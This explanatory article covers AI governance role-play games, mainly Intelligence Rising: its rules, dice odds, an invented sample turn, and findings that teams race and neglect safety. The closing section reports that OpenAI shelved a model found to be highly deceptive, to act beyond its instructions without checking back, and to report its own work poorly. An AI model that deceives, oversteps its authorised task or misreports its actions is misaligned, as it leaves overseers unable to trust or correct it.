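# Arms races and armed conflict in AI governance role-play games

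## What these games are and where their results come from

In an AI governance role-play game, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as AI grows more powerful. Researchers and charities run these games to teach people about the risks of advanced AI and to explore how rival states and companies might behave while it is being developed. The largest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed from 2017 onwards. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the people who ran the game saw in 43 sessions.

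### What happens in a session

A typical session of Intelligence Rising has eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play a technology company from each country, either Alphabet or Microsoft for the United States and either Tencent or Baidu for China. Within a team, players portray elected officials and their advisers, or a chief executive and senior staff. A standard session takes about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page about the game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the team behind the game had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, without success.

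The game is played in rounds, each representing two years. The teams negotiate, and then each team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team decides how to spend its research capacity, and can also attempt anything else its players think their government or company could do. Many actions are mundane, such as the American government offering more visas to AI researchers or Tencent recruiting through its video games. Others are blockades or secret cyber operations, and a team may hide what it is doing from everyone except the facilitator, who runs the game. The facilitator decides the result of each action and describes the new state of the world, from which the next round begins.

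Ten to fourteen years pass in this way, and the game usually continues until somebody develops radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game. "Radically transformative" means that its effects on society would be on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution, while electricity and the internal combustion engine count only as transformative. In Intelligence Rising, RTAI can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the designers define for the game as a system that acts on its own goals, or a wide range of specialised AI services that together are just as powerful. When a team deploys RTAI, a dice roll typically determines whether the system is safe, and therefore how the story ends.

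A discussion immediately follows the game. In the early games described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden, and the players judged how well they had served their roles' goals. The players also recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions, which helped the designers check for the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

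### Tabletop exercises and adjudication

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which people play decision-makers in a scenario, usually over several hours. A decision game is shorter and takes an hour or two. Players read a prompt and answer questions about what they would do, and their answers usually do not affect the scenario. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare, with a staff of adjudicators and note-takers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the choice between these formats as a trade-off between cost and detail.

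Adjudication is the process of deciding the consequences of players' actions, and it can rest on judgement, rules or dice. Some games use a matrix that compares the resources behind each action. Others appoint separate adjudicators, called a "white cell", so that players do not have to trust the facilitator's impartiality. Intelligence Rising has numerical scores and dice, but most decisions are free-form actions that the facilitator has to judge on the spot.

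The facilitators' judgement shapes the results. For example, when the American government team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitators have asked for extra checks, such as one representing opposition in Congress or a contest of influence representing the company's legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation is harder and rarer on the American side than on the Chinese. That difference comes partly from what players wanted to do and partly from how the facilitators ruled. The three facilitators also differed slightly, including on nationalisation and on how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe.

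### Games for teaching and games for research

A teaching game succeeds if players leave with a better grasp of the subject, whereas a research game has to produce data that researchers can analyse, and its design depends on the question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on a review by the wargaming scholar E. M. Bartels, who distinguishes four types of game that can inform policy. System exploration games draw out experts' views of how a problem works and how it might develop. Alternative conditions games compare what people decide in different circumstances. Innovation games look for new options, and evaluation games judge players' actions against a standard. Testing whether a particular rule makes players race requires an alternative conditions game, with everything else kept as constant as possible.

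Intelligence Rising was not that kind of experiment. Its designers call it primarily a teaching game, but "nonetheless useful for exploring plausible futures" because players have so much freedom. Early on, Avin and colleagues wanted both to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore how AI might develop and affect society.

The teaching purpose shaped the design, most clearly the speed of events. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking progress might be quicker than they had expected. The short timeline also kept the geopolitics familiar. By 2025 the designers had found the faster pace surprisingly accurate, which they had not intended. But players in 2020 faced a deliberately accelerated timeline, which may explain any haste in the teams' decisions.

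### From a three-person role-play to a structured game

The project began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He explored the idea of role-playing the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of that institute, and took part in a three-person role-play that "did not end well", according to CSER. Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher developed the exercise further, and by the end of 2019 the project had held more than 30 events, each with between 3 and 70 participants.

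Avin and colleagues chose role-play over ordinary forecasting because AI seemed to them to be the kind of problem the method suits. According to the literature on such games, role-play works well when the outcome depends on decisions that several parties make in response to each other, nobody has a good list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. It also helps if big changes are likely and the parties are in conflict. They thought AI probably met all of these conditions.

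The early games were almost entirely free-form. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from heads of government to companies, advocacy groups and the United Nations, and could try anything they had time for. The facilitators asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a basic income that kept most people content, and China preparing a small city on Mars. There was also news that AGI existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

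This variety was good for exploring, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across games. The designers did learn from the free-form period which roles the game needed. Players whose organisations had no access to advanced AI research, and no direct power to govern it, had few useful actions and tended not to change the outcome much. This is one reason the designers give for having so few teams.

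A five-day workshop in Oxford in September 2019 produced the first structured version of the game. It had eight fixed roles: the Chinese president and defence minister, the American president and defence secretary, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. It also had a technology tree showing which AI advances must come before others. After a second workshop in February 2020, the team moved online because of the pandemic. That April it started testing an internet version, which ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. In-person games resumed in 2022, the same year the team's charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, was set up to oversee the game.

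### The record of 43 games

The 43 sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and total almost 200 hours of play, or between four and five hours each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made no significant changes to the core rules of the online version in that time, and they excluded games that used a "policy tree", a mechanic they added in 2023. The sessions are therefore comparable in their rules, though some were played online and others in person. In-person players were often more engaged and inventive, while online players, Gruetzemacher told Axios, "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something". The facilitators noticed no direct effect of the format on the stories that emerged.

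Groups of many kinds asked for a session:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University course | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Courses, training programmes and student groups account for 19 of the 43 games. None of the categories covers government bodies, so most of the people who played presidents and ministers were probably students, researchers or staff of companies and NGOs. The five conference games had 20 to 60 participants, compared with 4 to 20 in the others. All five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Clients paid for 22 of the games.

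Twenty-one sessions took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore; eight were fully remote. Most of the groups came through word of mouth, which tended to reach people already interested in AI strategy and AI risk.

Most groups also knew more about AI than the general public does. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to enter those fields, and in another 14, at least a couple of players were doing one or the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the actions and stories more realistic. But it also means we can learn little from these games about how people with no background in AI would play, which is a limitation because the results depend partly on who plays.

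### How the facilitators compiled their findings

The findings come from the recollections of three people. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the resulting paper.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the date, the type of group, any changes to the rules, and an account of the main events from the early game to the end. The facilitator was also supposed to rank eleven themes, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers, by how strongly each had featured. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games (40%). About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client, which contained similar information.

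Alexander Saeri, the paper's fourth author, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator a document with that person's own forms, to refresh the memory, and led the group in settling on three questions:

- What do decision-makers need to know about the role and impact of AI over the next ten years?
- Which storylines, strategies and player behaviours keep coming back?
- How have the facilitators' own views changed?

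Each of the three facilitators first wrote a list of answers alone. In a joint session, they then put their answers on a virtual whiteboard as notes, grouped related notes and labelled each group. The question about recurring behaviour produced twelve groups, and most of the recorded information on races, theft, attacks and broken agreements comes from them.

Most frequencies in the record are given in words because nobody went back through the 43 games and counted. The side that is behind in the race attacks "in quite a few games", players use nuclear weapons "in a few games", and states compete directly with each other in "a large minority". These phrases can't safely be turned into percentages, since "quite a few" out of 43 might mean eight or twenty. For the 26 games without a form, they also rest largely on memory, and memories of the earliest sessions were nearly four years old. The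 wording still supports a rough order, in which "almost always" is more common than "often" and "often" is more common than "a few". Claims that something never happened are somewhat more reliable, because a single exception remembered by any of the three facilitators would have ruled them out.

### Two other exercises

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the AI 2027 scenario, runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. The exercise opens just after an American company has built an AI with superhuman coding ability, and someone plays the AI. The nonprofit says on its *About Us* page that the exercise has had more than 30 runs, but it describes their outcomes there in a few sentences.

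RAND, an American research institute, runs shorter "Day After" games in which all the players are on the same side. They work out what to recommend to the American president in an AI crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In October 2025 Girven, writing for the RAND team, reported a total of 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

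## Setting up the game: the rules and one worked turn

Avin and colleagues describe the first structured version of Intelligence Rising, which was a tabletop game. All 43 games in the record used the rules of the later online version, including those played in person with laptops and phones. CSER lists five versions: the online game, the tabletop game, an educational board game, a free-form role-play for large groups, and another for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Fixing the roles, resources and research options made sessions more consistent and easier to facilitate. This section describes the online version and its main differences from the tabletop game.

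### Teams and timetable

The four teams usually have two or three players each. Two teams are governments and two are companies, so each company has a home government to turn to and a rival company abroad.

In the first version, each player received one sheet about their organisation and another about their character. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of the priorities and powers of an American president, but not of a technology chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory. A facilitator with limited preparation time should therefore use it to help the company teams. In some of the earlier free-form games, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand.

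The number of teams can vary. In the board game that Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes, the companies may be OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a larger group can add Google or another firm, which creates another team that might deploy RTAI. *AGI development role playing game*, a variant that someone wrote up after playing Intelligence Rising, adds a team for the AI alignment community, the people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This team may have little to do, as the designers found with similar roles in the free-form games.

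*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, allows for four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each. In the game's first ten minutes, a team has to get into character, agree on a strategy and choose its first moves. That leaves little time to consider a rival's offer or draft an agreement carefully. A facilitator who wants more considered decisions can run fewer, longer rounds, but would then have to start with more advanced AI, or the game may end before anyone reaches RTAI.

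### Two actions a turn, one of them in public

After negotiating, each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything a government or company might do apart from research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the limit of two creates an "attention economy". If a government uses one action on a military crisis and the other on recruiting researchers, it can't regulate anything that turn. A third action would let governments regulate without giving up as much else, and this change would be easy to test.

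Each team must make at least one of its two actions public, but it can keep the other secret, along with its research. Teams know that their rivals may have made a hidden move, so they may suspect even a team that has hidden nothing. The facilitator could require both actions to be public, or give rivals a chance of discovering a secret one. The player-made variant allows each team up to two public actions and one private one.

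Promises are risky because all the teams commit at the same time, so a team can't see whether its partner has kept its word before acting. Agreements aren't enforced automatically either, although an optional defection check has each party secretly say whether it complies. If the facilitator resolved the public actions before asking for the secret ones, teams could at least use their secret actions to respond to the public ones.

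### Power scores and dice

Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. Teams use hard power for military action and soft power to shape public opinion, attract researchers and develop legislation. They use cyber power to attack other teams' computer systems or defend their own. The budget pays for researchers and for increases in the other scores. The scores help determine whether an action succeeds, and successful actions change the scores, so a team has good reason to build up its strength early.

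The facilitator resolves an action by rolling several six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. Each die therefore succeeds one time in three. If a single success is enough, the chance of succeeding with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ:

| Dice | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 6 | 91% |

The facilitator still influences the outcome of a dice roll by deciding how many dice a player gets. Giving an attempt to nationalise a company two dice instead of four cuts its chance of success from 80% to 56%. It helps to announce the number of dice and the reason for it before rolling, so that players can object and a note-taker can record the ruling. The same applies when players invent something that the rules don't cover. In the first structured games, some players proposed new products or set up new organisations, and the facilitator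 had to decide what these could do.

### Research and the technology tree

Research has its own resource, AI R&D capacity, which represents a team's researchers, data and computing power. The first version of the game counted only researchers and called them "talent". A team could assign talent to research, which opened up new technologies, or to development, which made a technology usable. The team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Avin and colleagues deliberately made talent scarce to create competition and push players towards more inventive solutions.

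According to the *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* slides, a team must assign all its talent every turn, so it can't slow down in the race by leaving researchers idle. A facilitator who wants restraint to be a real option should let teams hold capacity back and always include safety research among the available projects.

The dice also affect how teams spread their effort. Suppose that one success completes a project and a team has six dice. Putting all six on one project gives the team a 91% chance of completing it. Splitting them evenly between two projects gives the same chance of completing at least one, and about a 50% chance of completing both. Splitting is usually better, unless the team needs one particular advance before a rival gets it.

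The technology tree determines which advances are available. The first version had many boxes, each with its own products and capabilities, and the growing number of options overwhelmed players. Some chose at random or took the first option that seemed good enough, while others aimed for one distant technology. Avin and colleagues thought the overload was partly an artefact of the game, but that real decision-makers might face the same problem if AI progress speeds up AI research.

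The online version has just two lanes. One covers language and world-modelling, meaning AI that can represent how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments. There are four levels, and basic research at the fourth leads to RTAI.

New technologies also raise a team's scores. The slides give three examples from the first level of the language lane:

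| Card | Type | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| General Language Model | Paper | +1 talent |
| Prompt Continuation | Product | +1 budget |
| Automated Propaganda | Capability | +1 soft power |

The first of these bonuses creates a feedback loop, because successful research brings a team more researchers, who can do more research the next turn. The designers had seen something similar in 2019 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where a concentration of talented researchers produced breakthroughs that attracted more researchers. The loop also makes an early lead harder to overturn. A facilitator who wants a closer race can give the bonus to every team when one publishes its research, which would also give rivals a reason to welcome openness.

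The number of levels largely determines the length of the game. If a team puts three dice on the next level every turn, and one success is enough to clear it, the team needs 5.7 turns on average to clear four levels. That is consistent with the five to seven turns in a typical session. Adding a level would give the teams more time to negotiate before the endgame.

### Concerns, global stability and elections

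After the facilitator resolves the actions, the world reacts. The online version introduced "concerns", harmful consequences of AI applications that players can try to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and generate concerns for governments to deal with, unless the governments regulate early or invest in foresight. In most games, the companies outpaced the governments. Because the designers built this tendency into the rules, the result isn't independent evidence that real governments will fall behind.

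The 2023 policy tree draws on newer research into how to govern the most advanced AI systems. Governments will probably regulate more when players can see a set of policies than when they have to think of every policy themselves. Governments in the 43 recorded games did not have this help, so their results may not be comparable with those of the current game.

A single score tracks how well the world is holding together. The first version called it "world chaos" and used it to represent AI's harmful side effects, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. Later versions track global stability instead, and everyone loses if it reaches 0. In the recorded games, it tended to fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four. At that rate it would reach 0 around turn six or seven, which is about when many games end anyway.

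All four teams share the global stability score, so each has a reason to let the others protect it. A company that releases a harmful product keeps all the extra budget, while the loss of stability affects every team. A facilitator can start the score higher to give players more room for mistakes, or take some soft power from the team that caused the harm, in addition to the shared loss of stability.

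The United States also holds a presidential election every two turns, or four years of game time. A new president may drop the previous one's agreements, so other teams have reason to get what they want from Washington before the vote, or to wait until after it. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Someone comparing several sessions should fix the election results in advance, because otherwise a difference between two games might come from the president rather than the rule being tested.

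### How teams win and how everyone loses

The first version had no formal victory conditions, but the online version does. In the *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* slides, a team wins if it safely develops RTAI, or if its hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget stays 3 higher than the next highest score for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if somebody develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

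The first way to win encourages teams to specialise in one kind of power and watch each other's scores. It also gives the other teams one turn to stop the leader, by building up their own strength or reducing the leader's. The second way to win gives every team, including the governments, a reason to want RTAI for itself.

The game has no victory condition for preventing a disaster, so if the four teams agree to stop before RTAI and keep the peace until the last turn, they avoid losing but do not win. Players who reject a pause under these rules may simply be trying to win. A facilitator can add a shared victory, for example if global stability is at least 4 at the end and nobody has deployed an unsafe system. The player-made variant instead gives each team its own secret goals, and the facilitator may declare a winner based on how well the teams met them.

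### An invented turn

The following turn and its numbers are invented. To keep it simple, a team rolls one die for each point of the score it uses, and using a score doesn't lower it. Each success raises a score by one point or deals with one problem. For research, one success completes a project. Everyone can see the scores, but not the secret actions.

In turn three, global stability is 5, and the one open concern is a wave of fraud by people using AI. Alphabet has reached the second level of the language lane, and Tencent has reached the second level of the reinforcement learning lane.

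The American government uses its public action to try to pass a law against AI fraud. It rolls five dice for soft power and gets two successes. In the same turn, Alphabet lobbies against new regulation and gets one success from three dice. Neither team knew what the other would do. The facilitator subtracts Alphabet's success from the government's two and rules that a weaker law passes, which is still enough to deal with the fraud. The government uses its second action and its budget to hire researchers, and gains one point of R&D capacity.

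China publicly hosts a summit on AI safety, but none of its four dice succeeds, so the summit ends without a statement. In secret, it spends money on its cyber forces. It rolls five dice and gets two successes, which raises its cyber power from 5 to 7. Alphabet and Tencent each build data centres and gain one point of R&D capacity. Tencent also tries to improve its computer security but fails.

The teams have meanwhile assigned the R&D capacity with which they started the turn:

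- Alphabet puts three dice on the third level of the language lane and succeeds. It puts its other two on a commercial product and fails.
- Tencent secretly puts all four of its dice on the third level of the reinforcement learning lane, and succeeds.
- China puts two dice on automated propaganda. It succeeds and gains one point of soft power.
- The United States puts two dice on a tool for detecting fraud, and fails.

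The facilitator now tells everyone about Alphabet's breakthrough and describes a flood of fabricated news. This is a new concern, and global stability falls from 5 to 4. The scores have changed as follows:

| Team | Hard | Soft | Cyber | Budget | R&D capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 3 |
| China | 5 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Alphabet | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 → 6 |
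| Tencent | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 → 5 |

China's cyber power is now 3 higher than the United States', so China wins if it keeps this lead through turn four. The American team could spend its budget on cyber defence, which would give it an 87% chance of gaining at least one point. But China may add to its own score in the same turn, and the Americans have to commit before they know whether it has. They also have only two actions, and they have a new concern to deal with and an election at the end of the turn.

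Only the facilitator and Tencent's players know that both companies can now try for the fourth level. The Americans think Alphabet is alone in the lead, and may decide it is safe to slow it down. If the facilitator had kept the scores secret as well, China could have won before anyone noticed its lead. Deciding what players can see is therefore one of the first steps in preparing a session.

### The safety check

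When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator sets a probability that the system is safe and rolls for it. With a ten-sided die, for instance, a system that is 80% likely to be safe passes on eight of the ten numbers. Each deploying team gets a separate roll, and one failure means a bad ending for everyone, including the teams whose own systems passed.

If each system is safe with probability *p*, and the rolls are independent, then *n* systems are all safe with probability *p*ⁿ. The risk grows quickly with the number of systems:

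| Chance that each system is safe | One system | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

For three systems together to be as safe as one system at 0.80, each would need a safety probability of about 0.93. This matters because several teams often reach RTAI at the same time, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed.

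The rule gives a leading team a reason to help a careless rival. Suppose one team's system has a 0.9 chance of being safe and another's has a 0.6 chance, so the chance that both are safe is 0.54. If the first team makes its own system perfectly safe, that chance rises to 0.60. If it instead helps the second team improve by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance rises to 0.63.

The victory conditions work against this caution. Suppose a team expects a rival to deploy whatever happens, and values its own victory at 1, a collective loss at 0 and the rival's victory at *v*. Its own system is safe with probability *p*, and the rival's with probability *q*. If the team deploys, it wins when both systems are safe, so deploying is worth *p* × *q*. If it holds back, the rival wins with probability *q*, so holding back is worth *q* × *v*. For any *q* above 0, deploying is better whenever *p*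 is greater than *v*.

A team with an 80% safe system will therefore deploy unless it thinks a rival's victory is at least 80% as good as its own. Players who care only about winning have a *v* of 0 and should deploy almost anything. The facilitator can raise *v* by telling teams before the game that any safe ending earns most of the points.

The facilitators judged safety slightly differently, so the same safety work could earn a better chance in one session than in another. A written scale would help, perhaps starting at 0.5 and adding 0.1 for each completed safety project, up to 0.9. Players would then know how much another turn of safety research could improve their chance before deciding whether to deploy.

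Separate rolls also assume that the systems fail independently. Real systems built with similar methods might share the same flaw, so they would tend to be safe or unsafe together. If three systems at 0.80 were always safe or unsafe together, the chance of a safe ending would be 0.80 instead of 0.51. A facilitator could represent this with a single roll for all the teams that used the same safety research.

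## Why companies and states race

Racing is the usual course of a game of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three forms, which differ in how much governments take part:

| Form of race | How often it appears | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | Almost always, when all research is public | Leave companies largely alone |
| Between states, through companies | Most games | Back companies, fund them, buy from them or form partnerships with them |
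| Directly between states | A large minority of games | Often nationalise a company or form a partnership with it |

The frequencies overlap because a game can pass from one form to another and partnerships count under both of the state forms. The first frequency covers only games in which companies did not keep their research secret, and the facilitators give no figure for games in which they did. Secrecy may slow a race, since a team can't respond to a breakthrough it hasn't heard about, but it may also lead teams to assume the worst about their rivals.

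Each company's only corporate rival is usually foreign, so a race between the companies is also a race between their two countries, and each government has a reason to help its own company. In quite a few games, American companies get government resources in return for agreeing to develop autonomous weapons.

Which governments get involved also affects who wins. If both stay out, Western companies tend to reach RTAI first, but often without dealing with safety. The race can be closer if only the Chinese government gets heavily involved, though China still has to overcome American companies' advantage in talent. American players often decide along party lines how much freedom to give companies, so an election can change the form of the race mid-game.

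### Research that speeds up research

Teams compete hardest for AI R&D capacity. Companies favour projects that increase it, either directly or by attracting talent. They also recruit abroad and poach staff from each other. In one example, Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, while China invests in making its own computer chips.

This competition is hard to opt out of. When a company poaches a unit of talent from a rival, it gains one unit and the rival loses one, so the gap between them changes by two. Since successful research brings in more talent, a team that ignores the competition for a turn or two may be unable to catch up.

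Computing power is scarce too, and teams compete for it in most games. One participant asked for a separate rule to represent it, and the designers added one.

It is less certain how closely this matches the real industry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the rise of DeepMind's competitors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, has challenged the idea that one laboratory will attract everyone. They think computing power now concentrates the field instead, because only a few companies can afford enough of it.

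### Why safety work comes last

Companies aiming for RTAI either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to share the cost. They put most of their capacity into basic research. When RTAI is close, they rush to assign capacity to the missing safety projects and urge other teams to do the same.

The growth of R&D capacity gives them a good reason to work in this order. Suppose a team starts with four dice and gains one after each turn of research, but none after a turn of safety work. It plans three turns of research and one of safety:

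| Order | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total research dice | Total safety dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 4 safety | 4 research | 5 research | 6 research | 15 | 4 |
| Safety last | 4 research | 5 research | 6 research | 7 safety | 15 | 7 |

The team that leaves safety until last does just as much research and almost twice as much safety work. But it needs turn four to go as planned, because at the end of turn three it has finished its research and done no safety work. If a rival is about to deploy, the team has to choose between waiting and deploying a system without any safety work. A facilitator can discourage teams from leaving safety until last by requiring a safety project at each level before the next level opens.

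Real safety work may be even harder to postpone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a company may not have time to adapt safety research to a system it wasn't designed for, or may lack the technical ability to apply it. They conclude that coordination on safety probably can't wait until the last moment.

Safety also benefits teams that don't fund it, since a single unsafe system gives everyone a bad ending. Company players spend a fair amount of time persuading both governments, including the rival's, that AI safety matters. Some also do their own safety research or set up a joint organisation with a government. Yet companies often cut corners on safety in the endgame, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call hypocritical. That may be a little harsh, since players can sincerely want safety and still refuse to be the only ones funding it. A company that funds safety research by itself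 falls behind, whereas a government that funds everybody's safety research leaves the gap between companies unchanged.

In almost every game, at least one team champions safety, sometimes only from midway through. The facilitators suggest that this may reflect a player's own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Having such a team doesn't guarantee a good ending.

The facilitators found that companies acted less responsibly than either government, especially in the endgame. Players on the Chinese government team often put research capacity into safety, or had Tencent do so. Since all four teams usually draw their players from the same group, ignorance of AI risk is unlikely to explain the difference. The company roles, including what players expect a technology company to do, probably matter more.

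### Governments that react too late

Governments could slow the race or pay for safety early, but they usually respond to problems that have already appeared. Government players often struggle to think of effective regulations. Some are still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons even when companies are automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI.

In some games, governments take strong measures on AI safety early on and then shift to other goals. The American team may also spend the turn before an election trying to win it. AI becomes the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end, so the fictional voters rarely give a president much reason to put AI first.

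The rules contributed to this delay, but players had some choice in how to use their two actions each turn, and most didn't treat early decisions about AI as limiting their later options.

### How the blocs form

The facilitators introduce the four teams as separate, but the players usually form an American and a Chinese bloc. The Chinese government and company players spend most of their turns at the same table, planning their actions together without being told to. The American government players have to work harder to coordinate, and often spend the early turns trying to persuade the companies to agree on a joint strategy.

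These alliances tend to become more formal as RTAI approaches. Around the middle of the game, American companies may set up a joint safety organisation or partner with their government to develop AI. Later, China often nationalises its company, while American companies tend to join a public-private partnership. In many of these partnerships, the companies keep the final decision on deploying RTAI and the government provides military protection.

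American companies usually want something in return for cooperating, such as lighter regulation, and they act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. They can bargain because they grow rich and influential during the game. By the later turns, their research capacity and available cash may match or exceed what the government can spend on AI.

The line-up of one company per country encourages these blocs, and so do the players' assumptions. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. They may be right to portray a Chinese company as readily obeying the state, but the game can't confirm it. A facilitator could test how much the line-up matters by adding a second company on each side or one from a third country.

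### Why several teams finish together

The race often has more than one winner, with several teams developing RTAI on the final turn.

Companies and states race partly because breakthroughs spread. A team may publish the basic research behind RTAI, or the facilitator may introduce it as an independent discovery. Several companies can then put their capacity into training and deploying a system in the same turn. Theft can have a similar effect.

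The length of a round also produces ties. The facilitator resolves two years of actions at once, so a company that is six months ahead can't finish six months earlier. Real leads are probably too short to show up in a two-year round. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage.

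The ties are therefore consistent with a close race in the real world, but they can't show what a company would do with a three-month lead. To explore that, a facilitator could make each of the last few rounds represent three months.

### No team chose to wait

In the recorded games, no team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost all games. Many players knew about AI safety, and company players had often spent part of the game telling others how important it was.

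This is the strongest finding on racing in the record, but it covers only a narrow decision by teams that already had RTAI within reach. It doesn't rule out a delay for some other reason, such as a diplomatic one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that pausing AI development before anyone reached RTAI frequently led to better outcomes. The two findings are compatible because the decisions come at different points in the game. Before the last level, a team that pauses loses some progress, and its rivals can stop at a similar point. Once a team can deploy, waiting means giving up a possible victory that a rival may be ready to take. Cautious players may also have held back earlier, so that their games reached the final decision later, in a safer state, or not at all.

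The effect of the pauses themselves is harder to judge. They gave teams time to check that their systems were safe, but players who agree to pause may already trust each other more than most, so their games might have gone better anyway. The facilitators also thought such caution was perhaps less realistic, and they don't say how many games included a pause.

### What the rules explain

The victory conditions alone could produce the finding, since they reward deployment but not restraint. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed government teams building up their power scores partly because a high score could win the game, which is some evidence that players followed the victory conditions.

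The way the game ends adds to the pressure to race. A game usually stops at RTAI, so a team that waits can't show in later rounds that its caution was worthwhile. By then the players have been playing for about four hours and may want to find out what happens. Waiting also doesn't remove the gamble, because the facilitator typically still rolls a die even when the teams have kept an agreement to hold off until they are highly confident that a system is safe.

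Waiting is especially risky when a round is long. Suppose a team's system is safe with probability *p* now and *p′* after further work, and waiting carries a chance *c* of losing the opportunity to win, for instance because a rival deploys first or global stability collapses. A team that cares only about winning should wait if *p′* × (1 − *c*) > *p*, which means *c* < 1 − *p*/*p′*.

To improve its chance of safety from 0.7 to 0.8, the team should therefore accept a risk of up to 12.5% that a rival finishes first. If a delay lasts a full round, the risk could easily be higher, because rivals have two more years to finish. If the risk over those two years is 60%, the same steady rate gives a risk of only about 5% over six weeks. The team should then wait if it can fix a fault in six weeks, but deploy if the fix would take two years. Players never get the option of a six-week delay if the game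 only offers delays of a whole round.

The rules are enough to explain why nobody waited, although no one has shown that they are the whole explanation. A facilitator could test this by running some games in which every team wins if the ending is safe, and others in which play continues for two rounds after RTAI. If teams still never waited, the rules would be a less convincing explanation.

### Two real delays in 2026

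AI companies did hold back for safety reasons in 2026, though neither of the following cases involved RTAI. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, of staying within its authorised task and of reporting what it had done.

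OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But the company kept developing new models, and on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version.

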